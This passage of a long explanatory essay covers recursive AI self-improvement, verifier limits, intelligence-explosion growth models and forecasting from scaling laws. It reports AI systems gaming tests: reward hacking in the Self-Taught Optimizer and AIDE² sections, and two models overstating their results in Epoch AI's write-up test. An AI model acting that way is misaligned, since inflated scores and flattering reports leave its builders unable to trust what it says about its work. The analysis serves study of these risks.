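| Fairly good | 27 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 66% |
| Useless | 18 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 30% |

With the fairly good checker, the model might rise from 30 percent towards 66 percent. It then stops improving because it now produces answers like the 41 that the checker accepted, and the checker accepts them all again, including the wrong ones. The model can improve further only if the checker improves too. The gap between how well a system can check answers and how well it can produce them limits this kind of training, and each round narrows that gap.

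The gap is often small when a model checks its own work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews several studies in which models criticise and revise their own answers. The models usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse. Many also fail to fix a mistake when shown where it is, so they can lack the ability to correct errors as well as to find them. Most of these results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Newer models may do better, and checking was among the habits that Gandhi and colleagues taught to Llama.

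A related danger is model collapse. If each generation of models trains on unfiltered text from the one before, rare words and ideas disappear and the outputs become more alike. A good checker or fresh human data can reduce this effect.

Many successful systems avoid the problem by letting something else do the checking, such as a program's automatic tests. Tan and colleagues found that 69 percent of 45 recent self-improving systems rely on targets that a machine can check. They also counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and sorted the fields into five levels by how people check the work:

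1. running tests or comparing with a known answer
2. running a simulation
3. reproducing a reported result
4. carrying out a laboratory procedure with instruments
5. asking experts to judge, with no right answer to compare against

Of the 55 loops, 53 were in fields at the first three levels. Models scored between 68 and 81 percent on exam-style questions about economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, all at the fifth level. Yet these five fields had only one loop between them, for classifying criminal charges. Robotic manipulation, where models scored only 13 percent, also had one. The difficulty of checking predicted the number of loops better than the models' capability did.

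This count shows where researchers have chosen to build loops, and they tend to start where checking is easy, so it doesn't prove that loops would fail elsewhere. But it does give reason to doubt that progress in coding will spread automatically to fields with no reliable test.

Even automatic tests can mislead. While developing the Self-Taught Optimizer, Zelikman and colleagues found a solution with a reported accuracy of more than 1,000 percent, because it returned its predictions in a format that the scoring formula handled incorrectly. This is reward hacking, raising the score without doing the task better. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking in AIDE² on a kind of programming that the system had not practised. The rate fell from 55 to 32 percent during the run, although nobody had selected for that. They had used scores hidden from the research agent to decide which rewrites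 to keep, so a trick that raised only the visible score did not make a rewrite more likely to be kept. Still, at a rate of 32 percent, a builder can't simply trust the scores such an agent reports.

Some systems also try to improve the checker. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops a reviewer alongside its coding agent. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, further self-improvement raised the accuracy of a human-built mathematics grader from 56 to 60 percent on the full set of problems. This suggests that checking can improve through the same process as other skills. But measuring the improvement in grading required marks from human experts, so the process still depended on an external check.

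### Is there a threshold of self-reference?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that self-improvement stalls for a deeper reason. They start from von Neumann's claim that machines below a critical size can only build simpler machines. Von Neumann linked this size to self-reproduction, and found that a machine that copies itself needs both a part that does the building and a description of the whole machine.

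A program can contain a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. A programming trick called a quine does this by using the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy. An English version is: *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole thing. A theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can obtain its own complete code and then do any computation with it.

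Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, tries out changes in the simulation and then rewrites itself. They call this ability introspection, and suggest that only systems with it can keep improving themselves without outside help. They think today's language models fall short of it. Models can describe some of their own behaviour accurately, but nothing suggests that they have full access to their own workings or the power to change them.

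Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis and say that their assessment of current models does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The theorem shows that a program can contain a full description of itself, but not that it needs one to improve. They also prove that even a program with complete access to itself has no general method for telling whether a change is an improvement.

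Results from coding agents suggest that this second difficulty is the more pressing one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could read every line of the scaffolds they were changing, but they had trouble working out which changes would help. An AI company's loop also relies less on one model's introspection, because the company's agents can read its training code, data and test results as ordinary files.

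Researchers could test a modest version of the claim by giving three identical agents the same budget to improve themselves. The first could read its own code and the records of its failures, the second could read only its code, and the third could read neither and would have to write replacements from a list of scores. If reading the code made little difference, self-reference would probably not be what limits these systems.

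### Can AI systems discover better training methods?

Improving a scaffold is a small part of building AI. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested two models on something closer to the whole job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, without having seen it. Each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

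Two newer models already had information about the human method, so their results are hard to interpret as a test of invention. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that having the right idea is not enough.

Kirgis and colleagues had tried a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which Kapoor and Salvaggio both discuss. The test used unpublished papers, and their original authors rejected the agents' work. It covered only two research questions, too few to give a success rate, and Epoch's test involved a single discovery, so neither shows how often AI would succeed across the field.

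Differences in the kind of work probably reconcile these failures with METR's finding that help from AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. Much of AI development consists of making something run faster or score higher when a test is available, which AIDE² does well. Epoch's models also had a measurable goal, but reaching it required a new idea, and testing each idea cost money. A company can gain a lot from AI that is good at the first kind of work while people still supply most of the ideas.

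### What to select, and how to find out

Extending the version with the highest score is a reasonable first guess, but a builder who always does so will often choose wrong. When the Darwin Gödel Machine always extended its top scorer, its final score on SWE-bench was 10 points lower than when it also extended weaker versions. Keeping the weaker versions takes almost no storage, because an agent's scaffold is only a set of files, and the builder can judge each version by its descendants' scores using existing test results.

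The same applies to anyone watching for danger. In the *Hyperagents* experiment, the task agents all scored about 0 on mathematics grading before the trial began, and no one could have told from those scores which programs would soon gain 60 points and which would gain none. A company that reports only its models' scores could miss a large rise in their ability to make improvements. To detect this, it would have to test the improver separately, by freezing it and measuring how much it can improve a standard system within a fixed budget.

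Running two improvers ten times each to compare them would cost $440,000 if each trial cost as much as a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. That expense may explain why AIDE²'s comparison had only three runs on each side, but a company that trains frontier models could easily afford it.

A longer experiment could settle whether systems keep getting better at improving themselves as they become more capable. Researchers would let a system improve itself for, say, 20 generations and save a copy of the improver after every fifth. They would then give each copy the same agents to improve, in fields where the system had not practised, and the same total budget for proposing, running and checking changes. The tasks would have to be hard enough that no copy came near a perfect score, because near-perfect scores can hide differences between improvers. Repeating the experiment with a stronger underlying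 model would show how much the results depend on the model and how much on the scaffold.

They would also need a second family of agents that a fixed improver had raised to the same scores. If those agents were just as good at improving others, capability itself would be the cause, and builders could use ordinary scores as a rough guide to improving ability. If they were clearly worse, two systems with the same score could go on to improve by very different amounts, and builders would have to measure improving ability directly in every generation.

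## Do the gains compound or fade?

A system can get better at improving itself and still slow down, if the remaining improvements get harder faster than the system gets better at finding them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote this race as a ratio:

speed of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power, the top of the ratio, is the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance, the bottom, is how hard the system is to improve. If the system works on itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence, so the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes.

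*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) works out two cases. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system ten times as intelligent puts in ten times the effort but finds each step ten times as hard, so it improves no faster than before. Its intelligence then grows linearly, without an explosion.

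Benthall also argues that recalcitrance must become very high for one essential ability, prediction. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy cannot go beyond perfection, and the hardware limits speed. The system has no intelligent way to pick better starting assumptions without data, and it has to get data from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show how close today's systems are to them. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so AI systems could probably learn much more from the same data.

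Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, so nobody can put numbers into his ratio. Economists have a version that is easier to work with.

### An equation for growth

Let A be the level of AI technology on some scale. The standard equation is:

speed at which A rises = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly past progress affects the rate of further progress. (Many authors write the exponent as r, which is easy to confuse with the returns to research.) The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and k equals 1.

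| Exponent p | Effect on speed when A doubles | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 2.72 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as fast | 4 | 400 | infinite |

At time 1 the three cases differ by less than a factor of two, a gap that rough measurements of AI could easily miss. By time 1.9 the highest is about a hundred times the lowest.

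When p is 1.5, A reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 0.59 units of time, the next 0.41 and the next 0.29, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 2 units. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, and when p is 1, they all take the same time.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every future date. So a rising growth rate doesn't show that a process is heading for the kind of explosion in the bottom row of the table.

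### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that gives p a meaning. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. The model has this form:

speed of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them usually make less than twice the progress. The exponent β is above 0 because people find the easiest ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

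AI changes this if the researchers are programs. Suppose A measures the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. Putting that into Jones's equation and collecting the powers of A gives:

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes research 74 percent faster. If β is 0.5, the growing difficulty of finding ideas offsets part of that gain, and the percentage growth rate still rises by 23 percent with each doubling of A. If β is 1.2, the difficulty more than offsets the gain, and the growth rate falls by 24 percent with each doubling.

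In this model, the returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β. In the first example r is 1.6 and p is 1.3, and in the second r is 0.67 and p is 0.6. The two measures always fall on the same side of 1.

Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

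### Progress comes in steps

Progress is smooth in the equations so far, but a better system can help with research only once it is finished, which takes a full generation time. Here is the case with p = 1.5 again, next to a version with a generation time of 0.5.

| Time | Smooth growth | Growth in steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 2 | infinite | 8.8 |

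The stepped version keeps accelerating and passes 4,000 by time 4, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that in any loop like this, A reaches infinity by some date if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit. If the generation times halve each round, starting at six months, then three, then one and a half, they add up to a year. If each round instead takes six months divided by the number of the round, the times are six months, three months, two months, one and a half months and so on. These also keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so A can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains are. If the times shrink fast enough, even adding one unit to A each round is sufficient.

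The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, the doublings could not keep getting shorter like this, because building a chip factory takes time however fast the engineers think.

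Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, take only seconds, but they change a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains. If an intelligence explosion happens, he finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times fell, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they could fall no further, and finally level off.

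Steady growth at that speed might be no easier to manage. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no compounding, a company would make a decade of progress every year. The shortest possible generation time may matter more to a builder than whether p is above 1.

### Software on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research and the supply of chips stopped growing. They start with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

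Suppose research starts at one paper a month, the first doubling of that pace takes 2 papers, and the next two take 6 and 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

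To estimate r for real software, researchers compare how fast it has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical conditions | 3.5 |

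The image recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise the estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4 to account for gains missing from the data, such as entirely new abilities. They then lower it to 0.5 to 2 because past software gains came while computing power was growing quickly. They estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance of a software explosion under these conditions.

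Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The gains fade in that case, but AI software would still become about 30 times better in less than a year. Even a builder who was sure that gains would fade would have to prepare for that much improvement.

Training time could also hold progress back. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a company could use a 30-fold gain to train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Such a schedule would meet Ord's condition on generation times, but he expects training times to reach a minimum and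 stay there. Eth and Davidson agree that the question is open, though they think retraining would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the research. They want to know whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any more people or chips. Their test multiplies three numbers:

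strength of the loop = returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues take the returns to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

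They estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent per point. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

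Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true average is probably even lower than 9 percent. But that average covers more than a year, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points had raised productivity by 3 percent each, the other eight would have had to raise it by about 15 percent each to reach a fourfold gain, and the loop would already be at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It would be about 10 percent if the returns to research were 1.5, and about 31 percent if they were 0.5.

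Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive stages, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, then barely changes until somebody improves the other stage. The 15 percent figure also leaves out a slower loop, in which the company earns more money from better models and spends it on more chips.

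Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a basic assumption of Jones's model, that quality and quantity are interchangeable. In that model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli instead separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

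An explosion requires AI both to get cheaper and to take on more tasks. If AI gets cheaper but some tasks still require people, those people limit how fast everything else can proceed. If AI takes on more tasks but gets no cheaper, a company has to spread the same computing power over more work. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates.

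| | Central estimate of returns | 95 percent range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Each of the 200,000 simulations drew every uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, which makes it the more likely obstacle.

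The capability estimate depends on time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines that trend with data on how long research tasks take people, and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The data include only 15 tasks of more than four hours, and including tasks of one to four hours would cut the estimated returns from 3.45 to about 1.4.

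Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, while Tadepalli finds that an explosion may or may not happen. The two results are compatible because they apply to different times. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI adds to research in which people still play a large part. Tadepalli calculates where growth would end up if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate, with people and chips held fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers adds little when AI does a small part of the research, but it nearly doubles research effort when AI does nearly all of it. The loop could therefore be at about half the necessary strength today and reach the threshold later through ordinary progress in automation.

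Both papers also put the returns to research very close to 1. That is too close to tell with confidence whether growth would speed up or slow down, even if AI did all the research.

### Does research need ever more computing power?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which could be the biggest obstacle to an explosion. Experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week. If it adds a million AI researchers, it can choose its experiments more carefully, but it can still run only 1,000 a week.

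Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because an extra left shoe is no use on its own. If it is above 1 for research, many AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. Tadepalli reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it for AI companies in two ways, getting 2.58 when they counted all research computing and about zero when they looked at experiments close to the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

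Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that researchers could get around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could design better experiments and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. But Eth and Davidson concede that as the best models get larger, tests on very small ones may become less informative.

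Stronger evidence for a bottleneck comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without later improvements. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a 2.6-fold gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If people find better methods mainly because they keep working at larger scales, most of the gains could stop once computing power stops growing.

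Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns depends heavily on the choice of evidence. It is based on an average of four estimates of how fast software has become more efficient. Using only the estimate based on falling prices for running AI models would give returns of about 1.4, while using only the gains that do not depend on scale would give about 0.1, far too little for an explosion. Counting experiments as part of research effort would lower the central figure from 1.07 to 0.8.

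In practice, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments turn out to be a strict bottleneck, AI progress would still be rapid, but it could not outpace the supply of chips by much.

### Are the growth assumptions justified?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on growth assumptions its supporters have not justified. He says an extraordinary claim needs a great deal of evidence, and describing a self-improvement loop does not show that it will accelerate for a long time. He gives several reasons to expect that it won't, including bottlenecks, physical limits and ideas that get harder to find. For instance, it took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a steady pace.

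The chip example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without the returns falling below 1. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of researchers therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. Eth and Davidson estimate similar returns for AI chips. Progress in chip making still did not explode, because people did the research, as at Intel.

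Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Ord would reply that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. For the same reason, a steep curve on a conveniently chosen scale can't prove that an explosion is coming.

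Thorstad also objects that supporters assume the returns will stay high, which is harder to answer. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what any software can do on a fixed set of chips, and they don't know how far away that limit is. The estimates published since 2025 are the kind of evidence Thorstad wanted, but they leave the question open. He seems right that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably". That may matter little for a builder's precautions, since even six doublings before the gains faded would make AI software 64 times better.

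### What could a builder measure?

An AI company could measure most of the quantities in these models. According to Tadepalli, the most valuable one to measure is the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, compared with 24 percent for all the others together. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Ord wants them to report their generation times.

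The need for experiments is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheap alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, computing power is the bottleneck.

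We can't predict from any of these measurements how the process will end. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so a loop that is accelerating now may stall, and one that looks weak may accelerate later. Nor is a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic enough to predict the outcome, because doubling the pace of research once does not guarantee a second doubling.

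A company could, however, find out whether its gains are compounding now. It could give a project a fixed staff and set of chips, let several generations of AI systems do as much of the research as they can, and record how long each doubling of efficiency takes. The gains would be fading if the doublings took 30, 40 and 53 days, and compounding, even with no extra chips for experiments, if they took 30, 24 and 19. The company would not need to know λ, β or the elasticity of substitution, because the times would reflect them.

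The test would have to run for months, and probably more than once, since one lucky discovery could shorten a doubling. Its result would hold only for the range of capability it covered. Within that range, the builder could use it to work out how much time there is for safety tests. If those tests take three weeks and successive doublings take 30, 24 and 19 days, the third doubling will end before the testers have finished with the system that the second one produced.

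## How well do measured trends predict new capabilities?

If testers know that a system's last doubling took 19 days, they know roughly how long they have, but not what the next system will be able to do. To predict that, they have to extend a measured trend beyond its last point. Scaling laws have the best record of these trends.

### A worked extrapolation

During pretraining, a language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of that text. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the model is shown "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50 percent, the loss for that word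 is 0.69, and at 10 percent it is 2.30. OpenAI calls the average log-perplexity.

To fit a scaling law, researchers train several small models in the same way with different amounts of computing power, then look for a curve that passes through their losses. A common form is:

loss = floor + a ÷ (computing power)^b

The floor is there because nobody can predict text perfectly. Here is an invented case with three small training runs and two predictions.

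| Computing power | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | – |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The second measured drop is 80 percent of the first, and each predicted drop is 80 percent of the one before it. If this pattern continued forever, the loss would approach a floor of 0.50. So a company could use three cheap runs to forecast the loss of a run a hundred times larger than any of them.

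Measured trends predict a model's loss surprisingly well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as computing power increased over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

But a scaling law can fit the data well and still lead builders to train models inefficiently. Kaplan's results encouraged companies to build very large models and train them on relatively little text. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with a quarter as many weights as an earlier DeepMind model and more than four times as much text. Training each model took about the same computing power, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

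A scaling law also holds for only one way of training, and companies use this to measure their progress. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that they compare each new model with last year's curve. If the new model used 3 units of computing power and last year's methods would have needed 10 to match it, the methods have become about three times as efficient. Magic describes a similar calculation in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), where it spent about $4 million on a model that, by its scaling laws, would otherwise have cost more than $100 million.

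The curve predicts what a bigger model will score if the training method stays the same, but the training method is one of the main things that changes in a self-improving loop.

### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so random variation mostly cancels out, but an ability can depend on very few of those tokens. In a long calculation, most tokens are easy to predict, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong while hardly changing the average.

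In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) nevertheless proposes loss as a measure that all AI companies could share. His company, OpenAI, tests its models on private code that they have not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right token.

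Nobody could look at a rise from 40 to 47 percent and deduce that it would bring new mathematics. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's chart. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a member of the team that built GPT-4.5 who was cheerful about this unpredictability: "Lower test loss means greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways." Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Builders can use that forecast to decide when to start looking for new capabilities, but it doesn't identify which ones will appear.

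In 2022 and 2023 researchers argued about whether anyone could predict the abilities of larger models from smaller ones. Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected abilities they called emergent because small models lacked them, large models had them, and extrapolating from the small models did not predict them. On some kinds of arithmetic, for instance, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

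Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that the scoring had caused many of the jumps. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When the Stanford team counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, arithmetic improved smoothly. Scores can also jump when a task requires several subskills that each improve smoothly, because the chances of getting each one right multiply.

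Schaeffer's point was right, but it helps a builder less than it seems to, because users care whether the whole answer is correct. A year later, he and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend partly on how much probability a model assigns to the particular wrong options, which its average loss doesn't measure.

Forecasting has improved somewhat since then. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear at a particular loss, so builders can track loss instead of model size. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability show up earlier, and used this to forecast when it would appear in ordinary models. On the best of their tests, they could forecast as far as models with about four times the computing power, which is useful but not very far ahead.

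Some trends reverse. In one test, models judge whether a bet was wise in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

### The acceleration of 2024

METR's time horizon measures performance on tasks rather than loss. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the time people take. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure refers to how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model worked.

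The original ChatGPT model of 2022 had a horizon of 36 seconds, according to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, so this was a gain of almost nine doublings. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. CivAI found that several models of 2025 arrived one to three months ahead of that curve. That error is small for most purposes, but it grows over time. If horizons really double every four months, they are three months ahead of the old curve after the first doubling and nine months ahead after a year. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months and to 64 hours if it doubled every four.

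METR noticed the change early, though nobody had forecast it from the earlier trend. Its first report mentioned that horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points. *METR Time Horizons*, a later blog post, put the new doubling time at about 3.5 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same break in four measures: the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and an unusual coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then refitted each curve using only the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months.

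Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Two separate straight lines fit those measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Reasoning models had started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

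The explanation is plausible, since companies were using much more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation per answer. The measures that sped up also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. But the explanation was offered only after the speed-up, and a forecaster can't draw two lines without knowing that a new kind of model exists. Several other curves also predicted the held-out data well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate, and the curves' predictions differ enormously a few years further on.

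An explanation of a trend can at least produce a new forecast. *METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which horizons go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, because companies can scale reinforcement learning up to the level of pretraining only once. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described progress as rapid in late November 2026 and reported that it was getting harder to measure.

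### The sudden fall in loss

The strangest break is in loss, which scaling laws are supposed to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

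Under a standard scaling law, a company that increased its computing power at a steady rate would see loss fall more and more slowly. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the last. To get a sharp acceleration instead, OpenAI must have improved its methods, increased its computing power unusually fast, or changed something that affects the measurement.

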